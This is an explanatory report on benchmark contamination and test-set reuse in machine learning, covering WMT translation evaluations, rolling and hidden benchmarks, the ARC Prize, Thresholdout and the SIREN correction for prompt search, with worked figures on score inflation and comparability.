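*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) tested 80 models on fiction, news, code and scientific papers from July 2026. It measured how well each model predicted the text by how much those predictions could compress it. A compression rate of 7% means the text would shrink to 7% of its original size, so lower is better. Models that compressed new technical text well also tended to score higher on MMLU. If MMLU scores came mostly from memorised questions, they should be much less closely related to performance on text published after those questions.

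However, the models in this comparison range from about half a billion to 36 billion parameters, and larger models do better at both tasks. The overall relationship can therefore be strong even if many models of similar size are ranked wrongly. Tan and colleagues also caution that using recently published text does not guarantee a clean test, since new text can repeat old material.

Their results do show some progress between generations of similar size. Qwen3-8B compressed the new text to 6.80% on average, and its successor Qwen3.5-9B to 6.59%. The improvement was larger for computer science papers (7.22% to 6.76%), but there was almost none for news (8.61% to 8.60%). The newer model is slightly larger, and its developers could train it on more recent text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of better training methods.

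## What replacing the test set achieves and costs

If researchers write a test after a model is trained, the model can hardly have memorised the questions, and its developers cannot have tuned it to the scores. A new test set therefore deals with both contamination and adaptive overfitting, without anyone having to measure either first. But the protection weakens once researchers publish the test, and the new scores are hard to compare with the old ones. A new test set also does not help if developers have trained a model to suit the program that grades it.

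### A new test every year

Machine translation has long renewed its test sets each year through WMT. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers built the 2025 edition, which compared 60 systems. Teams submitted 36 of them, and the organisers ran the other 24, which were language models and online services. Human judges scored translations for 16 language pairs.

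To reduce contamination, the organisers looked for recent texts. The news articles came from February 2025, the social media posts from March and April, and the English fiction was an amateur story published in April. As in other years since 2019, all the texts were originally written in the source language. Recent Japanese fiction was harder to find. The organisers used two stories that had recently appeared in an online archive, but the stories themselves date from 1938 and 1942, so a language model may have been trained on other copies.

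The organisers also wanted harder texts because translation systems had improved. For news, speech and social media, they used a program that predicts from the source text alone how well systems will translate it. They averaged its predictions over each document, kept the documents that looked most difficult, and removed garbled ones by hand. For speech, they discarded 90% of the clips in the automatic step and about two thirds of the rest by hand. Choosing harder texts should make strong systems easier to rank, but it also makes the absolute scores a poor guide to how often a system will mistranslate ordinary news.

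For 14 of the language pairs, the judges marked each error in a passage as minor or major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100. The organisers collected two such judgments for every passage. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the top group, allowing for statistical ties, in 14 of the 16 pairs. Translations by professionals reached it in only six of the 15 pairs that had them.

### Last year's test becomes practice material

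In its call for the 2026 task, WMT (2026) suggested that teams use past test sets during development, and the University of Amsterdam did so. Its team planned to generate several translations of each text and have a language model choose the best (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026, *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*). To find a good judge, the team took about 200 English-Chinese and 200 English-Russian passages from WMT25, drew eight of the submitted translations for each, and compared the preferences of various language models and automatic measures with the human scores.

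The older automatic measures picked the best Chinese translation 14% to 18% of the time, compared with 12.5% by guessing. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which the team chose partly for its low cost, picked the best translation 20% of the time for Chinese and 36% for Russian. Using the WMT25 passages to make this choice turned them into a validation set, but the team still had WMT26 as a test set.

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, also used the two test sets in this order. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's translation model improved from 71.3% to 81.8% on WMT25 over five steps of training. One step barely changed the average score but worsened translations into some less common languages, so the developers added another step to correct this. They tested the finished model on WMT26, which came out after they had built it.

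The new test set stayed unseen only briefly. WMT planned to release the source texts on 18 June 2026 and gave teams until 2 July to submit translations. In November, the month of the conference, Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) was already using WMT26 as a public benchmark for more than 30 models and settings. WMT26 is still a clean test for models that finished training before June. For later models, readers have to trust that developers kept it out of the training data, as with older benchmarks.

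Yearly renewal works well for researchers who switch to each new test set. A group can tune on the 2025 set and report results on the 2026 set. If it also reports its 2025 result as a test score, the 2026 score is still sound, but the 2025 score may be too high. Researchers don't have to stop using old sets, as the long use of newstest2014 shows.

### Comparing scores from different years

Scores may fall on a newer test because it is harder, even if systems have not become worse. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues tried to measure the difference in difficulty by having people judge the same translation system on texts from WMT24 and WMT26. The table gives the share of passages with at least one major error for some of the nine target languages.

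| Target language | WMT24 | WMT26 |
|---|---|---|
| German | 22.9% | 37.1% |
| Spanish (Mexico) | 14.2% | 34.9% |
| Japanese | 14.6% | 28.9% |
| Chinese (simplified) | 14.4% | 18.1% |
| Italian | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| Korean | 29.9% | 19.3% |
| Average of all nine | 15.8% | 24.0% |

Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues conclude that WMT24++, an extension of the 2024 set to 55 languages and dialects, is much easier than WMT26 and mostly "solved" by the best systems. "Solved" seems too strong when a good system makes a major error in about one passage in six. The comparison also has weaknesses, most of which they acknowledge. The two rounds of judging took place in different months, with partly different judges, different competing systems and small changes to the scoring scale. The lead author helps to organise WMT, as disclosed in the paper. Even so, the average difference of 8.2 points is large, and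 the most likely explanation is that the newer texts are harder in most languages, though they seem to be easier for Korean.

This kind of double scoring can also link results from different years. Call the system in the table A, and suppose that a new system, B, makes major errors in 20.0% of the WMT26 passages. Set beside A's 15.8% on WMT24, B looks 4.2 points worse. On the same WMT26 passages, however, A makes major errors in 24.0%, so B is 4.0 points better. Subtracting those 4.0 points from A's older result gives an estimate for B on WMT24:

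15.8% − (24.0% − 20.0%) = 11.8%

The calculation assumes B would lead A by the same number of points on both sets. If B's error rate is instead the same fraction of A's on both sets, the estimate is 15.8% × 20.0/24.0, or about 13.2%. Results from one old system aren't enough to tell which assumption is better. With several old systems of different quality, researchers could fit a line relating the two sets of scores, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet.

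Linking also adds sampling error. If each test set has 1,000 independent passages and the correlation between A's and B's errors is 0.5, the 95% interval around the estimate of 11.8% is about plus or minus 3.4 points. Testing B directly on WMT24 would narrow the interval to about plus or minus 2 points, but B's developers may have trained it on the WMT24 translations, which have been public for years. Running the old system on the new test avoids this problem.

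The old system must be free of contamination. If A had trained on WMT24, its error rate there would be too low, WMT26 would look harder by comparison, and the link would make B look better than it is. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues do not name the system they used, so readers cannot check when its developers trained it. A link can also mislead when researchers apply it too widely. In the same paper's table, judged by the Korean results alone, WMT26 would appear easier by more than 10 points.

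Someone must also still be able to run the old system, which is difficult once a company has withdrawn it. WMT reduces this problem by requiring teams in its "constrained" category, for models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, to publish their models. The judging must stay the same too, but WMT changed it in 2026. It announced that judges would compare translations with one another, and that a translation would count as wrong if it ignored added instructions about tone, terminology or format. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the organisers' report in the conference programme as *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*. To link the two years properly, the same judges would have to score A's translations of both sets under the same rules.

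### The price of human judgment

The organisers of WMT25 collected 105,865 judgments for the 14 language pairs scored from 0 to 100. They report average times per passage ranging from 23 seconds (English to Ukrainian) to 101 seconds (English to Italian), which implies a total of about 2,100 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for one person. This total excludes the time spent on professional translations and on the two language pairs that used a more detailed scheme.

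To limit the work, the organisers had people judge only the half of the texts that the systems had translated most differently. The result for each English-Chinese system rests on 198 passages, and five of these systems, with scores between 83.4 and 84.4, were statistically tied. The passages are also not independent, because all of the English fiction came from two chapters of one story. A system that misunderstood a character's way of speaking could therefore lose points repeatedly.

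The judges often disagreed. Where several people scored the same passages, the average correlation between their scores was 0.23 for English to Chinese and 0.28 for English to Japanese. It was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, where the gap between good and useless translations was very large. Serbian uses both the Cyrillic and Latin alphabets, and some judges marked every word of a translation as wrong because it was in the Latin alphabet. They gave such passages anywhere from 10 to 90 points. A researcher who rescored 40 documents concluded that the official results may have underrated the University of Amsterdam's system, which mostly used the Latin alphabet.

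WMT saved money in 2026 partly by doing without human reference translations for many language pairs. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (*In the Blind*, 2026) built machine-made substitutes for 16 pairs, ten of which had no human reference. They generated up to 26 translations of each document with seven models, then used automatic measures to choose one. Human judges scored the chosen translations up to 17 points below the best competing systems. Computing BLEU against these substitutes rewards systems for resembling the models that produced the substitutes.

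### New texts, familiar measures

Because human judgment is expensive, the organisers of WMT25 used automatic measures to decide which systems people would judge. They aimed for about 18 systems per language pair, which left 23 English-Czech systems without a human score. They published the automatic ranking in advance in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which warns that the ranking might favour systems that use automatic measures to choose among their own translations.

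The automatic ranking put Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model based on Tencent's Hunyuan, first in every language pair but one. Human judges ranked it joint first in only two of the 16 pairs, English to Italian and English to Korean. The table shows some of its other results. The places count the professional translation as an entry, and a range of places means a statistical tie.

| Language pair | Automatic place | Place with human judges | Human score | Best system's human score |
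|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 1 | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| English to Chinese | 1 | 2–4 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| English to Icelandic | 1 | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| English to Japanese | 1 | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

The system was good for its size and the best in the constrained category for ten language pairs, but its automatic scores greatly exaggerated its lead. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues think its training may be the reason. The developers had rewarded the model for high scores from xCOMET, an automatic measure trained on human ratings, and from GEMBA, which uses a language model to grade translations. The organisers' automatic ranking used versions of both.

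This differs from adaptive overfitting to a test set because the developers did not need to see any WMT25 sentences. They had tuned the model to the measure, which would probably have overrated it on any other new text too. A replicated test set with the same automatic scoring would therefore have reproduced the inflated result, which only the human judges could correct in this case.

Many systems in the Arabic task wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. This failure is obvious, but a measure that does not take the requested language as input is likely to miss it. Kanojia and colleagues had the same problem with the WMT26 texts. When they used automatic measures to choose the best translation into Kazakh, 54 of the 198 chosen translations were in another language, nearly always Russian. Subtracting points for the wrong language solved the problem once they had noticed it.

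Tencent's *Hy-MT3* report shows how well different measures agreed with human judges at WMT26 about which of two translation systems was better. The best language-model judges scored about 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. A version of BLEU scored 0.885, and the largest version of xCOMET scored only 0.822. xCOMET is trained on human ratings, so it should do better than BLEU, which counts matching words, and in the past it usually did. One possible explanation is that developers have spent several years optimising for xCOMET and similar measures, while few still optimise for BLEU.

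Language-model judges may develop the same problem, since developers now train with them too. Cohere used one judge to reward its model and another, with the same type of instructions, to score the model on WMT26. Its model had the highest score in the comparison, with 83.6 points against 81.6 for the nearest rivals. That lead could partly reflect the model's training on this style of grading, although the texts were new to it. *Hy-MT3* has a related weakness, because one of its two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, graded its own translations of WMT26 and gave them the report's highest score on that test. In that case the ranking hardly depended on the judge, since a separate judge from OpenAI put DeepSeek's model within a tenth of a point of first place.

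### Adding dated questions

Programming tests avoid much of this difficulty, because a computer can check an answer by running it. They also suit a rolling benchmark, where organisers add new, dated examples on a schedule. LiveCodeBench, which Naman Jain and colleagues introduced in 2024, collects problems from programming contests and records when each was published, so users can score a model using only problems that appeared after its training data ended.

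The dates also help detect contamination. Jain and colleagues found that a DeepSeek programming model did much worse on problems published after about August 2023, shortly before its release. The drop occurred mainly on problems from the website LeetCode, which suggests that the model had trained on older LeetCode problems or their solutions.

A drop alone is weak evidence of contamination, because the later problems might be harder. Comparing models with different cutoff dates helps. Suppose a model scores 50% on problems from before its cutoff and 35% on later ones. A second model, whose training data ended before both groups of problems appeared, scores 45% and 41%. Then about 4 of the first model's 15 lost points are probably due to difficulty, and the other 11 may be due to contamination. The 11-point estimate would be too high if the new problems covered topics that the first model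 handles badly.

LiveBench applies the idea to a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and questions about recent news. When Colin White and colleagues launched it in 2024, they planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month, so that the whole test would change within half a year. Keeping most questions each month makes successive versions easier to compare, but a model released in the fifth month may have trained on questions from the first.

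SWE-rebench, from 2025, gathers programming tasks automatically from public software projects and marks a model's result as possibly contaminated if the tasks are older than the model. Automatic collection makes it practical to renew the tasks often. But faulty tests, a serious problem in SWE-bench Verified, are harder to catch when no engineer reviews each task.

A model's score on any rolling benchmark depends on which months the problems come from. If one model scores 60% on problems from January to March and another scores 63% on problems from April to June, the difference may come from the problems rather than the models. The organisers can rerun the old models on every new batch, which is expensive, or compare only models with results on problems from the same dates. They must also choose how many months to include. A shorter window keeps the problems more recent but contains fewer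 of them. A score of 60% has a standard error of 4.9 points with 100 problems and 2.4 points with 400.

### Rewriting old questions or writing harder ones

Altering existing questions takes less work than finding new ones. In GSM-Symbolic (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 problems from the school arithmetic test GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each by changing names and numbers. A model that had only memorised the original answers would fail on the new versions. Most models did somewhat worse on them, especially when the numbers changed. The same model's score could also vary by several points between versions of the test.

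Rewriting existing problems removes less of the effect of memorisation than writing a new test does. Every version of a problem requires the same steps, so a model that has learned the solution to the original can still apply it with other numbers. Rewriting can also make problems harder for reasons unrelated to memorisation, such as awkward arithmetic. The ranking of models may still be fairly stable, since most strong models kept their order even on the entirely new problems of GSM1k.

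Dynabench, a platform that Douwe Kiela and colleagues presented in 2021, instead makes the new questions as hard as possible for existing models. A person writes a question, sees at once how a model answers it, and tries again until the model makes a mistake. Other people then check that the question has a clear answer. Researchers can train a better model on the collected questions and repeat the process against that model. Adversarial NLI, an earlier test of whether one sentence follows from another, went through three such rounds.

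The method prevents a test from becoming too easy, and memorising old questions helps little when people keep writing new ones. But it selects questions that one particular model gets wrong. If two models each fail on a different 20% of all possible questions, a test made only of the first model's failures would give that model 0% and the second 100%. Real models share many of their errors, so the bias is smaller, but the targeted model is still at a disadvantage. Samuel Bowman and George Dahl objected in 2021 that such a test can also leave out skills the target model has already mastered. Nobody would then notice if a later model lacked them. WMT25's choice of difficult texts carries less of this risk, because the program that chose them did not use the competing systems' translations.

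### Competitions that use a test once

A competition can keep its test questions unseen until the end, score every final entry on them, and then retire them. D. Sculley and colleagues recommended this in their 2025 position paper. On Kaggle, contestants can submit a program that runs on the organisers' computers without internet access, so the questions need not reach anyone outside.

Competition organisers need new questions every time, and good ones are expensive. The final test in the first AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize, which Kaggle hosted in 2024, had only 50 problems. The winning team solved 29, or 58%, with a standard error of 7 points, so the test could distinguish the winner from much weaker entries but not from close rivals.

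A result from a single-use test is also difficult to build on. Someone who develops a better method a month later cannot enter, and if the organisers let people try the old problems afterwards, those problems gradually become an ordinary public benchmark. The winner of the second Olympiad prize solved 34 of 50 problems, five more than the first winner. Because the second set was new and harder, that difference greatly understates the progress between the two competitions, but measuring by how much would require running the first winner's program on the second set.

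## What can be done to make one test set last longer

New questions are expensive to write, and scores on them are hard to compare with older results, so many organisers keep a fixed test set and try to limit what developers can learn from it. They can hide the questions, restrict how many scores they give out, or adjust the scores to account for reuse.

### Hidden test sets

Organisers can hide the test set's answers, but contestants can still study the questions and answer them by hand. Contamination becomes very unlikely if organisers also hide the questions and run the contestants' programs themselves. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) rates scores from such private tests as the most trustworthy. But outside researchers cannot verify those scores and do not know what kinds of examples the test contains.

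One way to make a test set last longer is to keep its items private. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tests whether language models can judge if sentences are grammatical and translate English texts into another language and back, covering 30 languages in total. The researchers publish only a leaderboard and some examples that do not count towards the scores.

On the grammar task, the best model reached a Matthews correlation of 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this low score comes from the models and how much from flaws in the test sentences or their labels. Linguists checked one another's sentences, but they also selected those that current models found hardest. That selection can favor mislabeled sentences, because a model that judges one correctly is marked wrong. Burkert and colleagues acknowledge that speakers may disagree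 about some sentences in Quechua and Guarani. Taguchi and colleagues could find the poor reference translations in FLORES+ because anyone can read them, but nobody outside the project can check M-GATE in the same way.

One compromise is to keep the test secret until it has been used, then publish it. Cioppa and colleagues describe a "sealed exam", proposed by Cruz and Aji, in which developers submit their finished systems before an independent party runs them all under the same conditions. The organisers then release the questions and scoring code, which lets outsiders check everything but means that each exam can be used only once.

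### Submission limits

Scores reveal information about a test set even when it is hidden, so organisers often limit submissions. The limit has to be strict to make much difference, because inflation under the majority-vote attack grows with the square root of the number of submissions. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the organisers of one contest cut the limit from 50 to 10 submissions per team per day. Over the same number of days, that would still leave about 45% of the possible inflation.

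Contestants can also evade submission limits by opening several accounts. Cioppa and colleagues quote the organisers of ToothFairy2, a contest on dental scans, who counted only each team's latest submission but later found accounts with identical scores on many test cases. Independently trained models would be unlikely to produce such matches, so the organisers asked the account holders for an explanation, received no reply and removed the duplicates.

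It is safer to ignore the public scores when awarding prizes, as Kaggle also does. In the AIcrowd contest, the test items are neural networks that a program generates at random. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 final evaluation question* explains that the organisers would generate enough new ones to separate close entries in the final ranking. This removes the advantage of overfitting to the public items, but few fields can produce new test items so easily.

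### Slow leakage in the ARC Prize

The ARC Prize is a competition for programs that solve visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The program must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*, report that the private test had used the same 100 puzzles since 2019. Over four competitions, participants had received about 10,000 scores on them, each of which could reveal "a tiny but non-zero amount of information".

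The organisers called this a significant risk but did not measure any overfitting. The majority-vote attack would not work here, because a random grid is almost never right. The small number of puzzles is a more ordinary danger, because the score of a program that solves half of them has a standard error of 5 points. If a team tried 20 equally good versions of such a program with independent errors, the best score would be about 9 points too high on average.

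In 2025 the organisers replaced the puzzles and divided the hidden ones into a "semi-private" set and a private set, each with 120 puzzles. Under the new rules (ARC Prize, 2025), the live leaderboard showed scores on the semi-private set. The organisers scored entries on the private set only once, after the competition closed, and teams had to publish their code before learning the result. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,154 entries that year. Those entries could still leak information about the semi-private puzzles, but not about the private ones, which decided the prizes.

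Three teams appear both in an undated ARC Prize snapshot of the live leaderboard and among the final winners.

| Team | Live score, semi-private puzzles | Final score, private puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| the ARChitects | 16.94% | 16.53% |
| MindsAI | 15.42% | 12.64% |
| Guillermo Barbadillo | 11.94% | 6.53% |

All three final scores are lower, as they would be if the teams had overfit to the live leaderboard. But the two columns may not be for the same submissions, and the largest drop is only about 1.5 standard errors.

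Commercial models pose a different problem, because testing them requires the organisers to send the puzzles to the companies that run the models. ARC Prize's current testing policy requires these companies to agree not to retain the data. ARC Prize also plans a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. It acknowledges that some puzzles may still leak.

The organisers also compare public and semi-private scores. For ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version, they accept a submitted program's score only if the two are within 3 points. With 120 puzzles, a score near 50% has a standard error of 4.6 points, so a program that isn't overfitted to the public puzzles could still fail this check by chance unless the two sets are very closely matched.

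Keeping a test set secret also does not stop developers from training on similar puzzles. In one test, the output of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think included the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to particular numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor its colours. Chollet and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the model had been trained on ARC data. They argue that such training can raise scores on private puzzles that closely resemble the public ones, though they could not estimate by how much.

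ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games released in March 2026, has a small public set that shows the format but deliberately omits some of what is in the private games (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). This makes practice on the public games less useful, but it also makes overfitting harder to detect, because ARC Prize now has to accept differences of up to 15 points between public and semi-private scores.

Hiding a test set does not keep it difficult. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in 2026. The best score was 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. The programs ran without internet access on unpublished puzzles, so most of that gain probably reflects real progress on this kind of puzzle. But the test now has little room to measure further improvement.

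### Thresholdout

Another approach is to reveal less with each score. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a method called Thresholdout for an evaluator with two sets of examples. Developers can use the training set freely. Only the evaluator has access to the holdout set, which serves as the test set. The evaluator chooses a threshold, an amount of random noise and a budget, then handles each model as follows:

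1. It computes the model's average accuracy on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. It adds random noise to the threshold and checks whether the gap between the two averages is larger.
3. If the gap is within the noisy threshold, it returns the training average.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout average with some random noise added, and the budget falls by one.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

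Suppose the threshold is 3 points and the budget is 100. Three models might get these answers:

| Model | Training average | Holdout average | Noisy threshold | Answer | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81.0% | 80.2% | 3.3 points | 81.0% | 100 |
| B | 90.0% | 81.5% | 2.6 points | 81.8% | 99 |
| C | 83.0% | 81.2% | 3.1 points | 83.0% | 99 |

Model B has overfit to the training set by 8.5 points, so the evaluator reveals its holdout average with noise of 0.3 points. The developers of A and C learn only that their training averages are roughly right. This method defeats the majority-vote attack. The evaluator would normally answer 50.0% for a list of random guesses that is right on 50.0% of the training examples and 50.4% of the holdout examples, so the attacker would learn almost nothing about the holdout set.

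The noise makes the answers differentially private, which means that replacing any one holdout example would hardly change the probability of any answer. Models developed from these answers therefore cannot depend much on the peculiarities of individual examples.

The guarantee covers *m* models, even if developers design each one in response to earlier answers. With probability 1 − *β*, every answer is within *τ* of the model's population accuracy until developers have submitted *B* overfitted models, where *B* is the budget. Apart from constants and a small logarithmic factor, the required number of holdout examples is

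*n* ≈ √*B* · ln(*m*/*β*) / *τ*²

Going from 1,000 models to a million requires only about 1.7 times as many examples at 95% confidence. But the constants are so large that, by the paper's formulas, guaranteeing answers to within 5 points for 1,000 models with a budget of 10 requires about 70 million holdout examples. The method may work well with far fewer, but then the proof does not apply.

Its other requirements probably explain why public leaderboards have rarely adopted it. Modern networks can memorise their training examples. When Fregonara and colleagues deliberately trained models on test examples, every design scored at least 98.9% on them. If training averages are close to 100%, almost every model exceeds the threshold and uses up some of the budget. The evaluator could compare the holdout set with a validation set instead, but developers tune on validation sets too. One contestant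 could also exhaust the budget for everyone, forcing the leaderboard to close or find new data.

Thresholdout is also poorly suited to ranking. In the example, model C gets a higher published score than B even though B did better on the holdout set. The Ladder, which publishes only clear new records, fits a leaderboard better. Neither method helps with contamination. If a model has trained on both sets, its two averages will be close and Thresholdout will report the inflated score.

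### Correcting for automatic prompt search

Developers now use programs to search for the prompt (the instructions given to a language model) that gets the best results. Picking the prompt with the best benchmark score inflates that score, just as picking the best of many models does. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this the winner's curse and propose a reporting method, SIREN.

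Ideally, a developer would want to know how well the whole procedure works: what accuracy to expect on fresh data after running the search again and using the prompt it returns. SIREN answers a narrower question. It starts with the shortlist of prompts from one finished search and estimates how well a fixed rule for choosing among them would do on new questions. It keeps selection and evaluation apart in these steps:

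1. It takes a pool of questions that the search did not use and divides them at random into two halves.
2. It scores every prompt on the first half and gives better prompts more weight.
3. It calculates the weighted average of the prompts' accuracy on the second half.
4. It repeats this for ten random divisions and averages the results.

SIREN calculates confidence intervals by randomly reweighting the questions 2,000 times, which doesn't require rerunning the search. The intervals account for each question's effect on the choice of prompts as well as on their measured accuracy.

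Zhang and colleagues tested the method on maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They used 11 models, four search budgets and two search methods (random search and a prompt-tuning tool called DSPy). The table shows each reporting method's average distance from a reference value, in percentage points.

| Questions and search method | Best prompt, chosen and scored on the same questions | Best prompt, chosen and scored on separate halves | SIREN |
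|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Maths, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

SIREN matched the reference on whether the search had improved on the default prompt in 167 of 176 cases, while the best score on the same questions matched it in 109.

These comparisons make the winner's curse look larger than it is. The reference value is SIREN's own weighted average over 100,000 divisions of the same results, so SIREN should come close to it. The weights are also nearly equal. Prompts that score 30% and 40% get weights of 47.5% and 52.5%, so SIREN's estimate is about 35%, while a developer who used the better prompt could expect about 40%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the other methods differ from the reference partly because they choose prompts by different rules.

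The first two columns of numbers give a better estimate of the winner's curse, because both methods pick the best prompt but only the second scores it on questions that did not influence the choice. The two columns differ by 0.7 to 0.9 points in every row, which is much less than 3 points but enough to reverse a close comparison.

SIREN corrects for selection within one search, but not for contamination. It also needs questions that the search has never used. If developers repeat the search until SIREN gives a better result, they have used those questions in the search too.

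### Reporting practice

Researchers can compare systems more reliably on an old test set even if its organisers change nothing. For example, they can run a paired significance test, either by resampling the test sentences or by approximate randomization. Approximate randomization repeatedly swaps the two systems' outputs on randomly chosen sentences and counts how often the resulting gap in scores is at least as large as the real one.

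A significance test accounts for sampling error but not for a poor measure. In the Japanese-to-English task at WMT 2020, the NiuTrans system led Tohoku-AIP-NTT by 1.1 BLEU points, and Marie and colleagues found the difference statistically significant. The difference in chrF, a measure based on shared characters, was not significant, and human judges ranked Tohoku-AIP-NTT first.

A significance test does not account for earlier choices made on the same test set. Suppose a group tries 20 changes that do nothing, and each has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one will look significantly better is about 40%. The group should choose a change on the validation set and then test only that one on the test set.

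Reporting results on several test sets, including the newest, makes a field less dependent on one kind of example and can reveal gains that exist only on the old set. This works only if researchers report all the results. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the ARC-AGI puzzles, finds that scores drop by 10% to 20% between public and private tasks, but only 13 of 66 papers reported both scores. Some of the drop may occur because the public puzzles in the first version were easier.

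Rerunning a rival system avoids the scoring differences that make copied BLEU scores unreliable. If that takes too many resources, researchers can rescore the rival's saved translations, but this doesn't show how the rival would perform if it were trained on the same data as the new system.

Finally, researchers should disclose when they chose settings on the test set, which can be hard to tell from a paper. Fregonara and colleagues found that the published code for three well-known image models, DeiT, BEiT and MAE, labels ImageNet's validation set as the "test" set. A group that keeps its test set separate will look worse beside test-tuned results and may have trouble publishing. If papers disclosed test-tuning, readers could compare test-tuned models with one another. The scores would still be too high, but rankings among such models hardly changed in Fregonara and colleagues' experiments.
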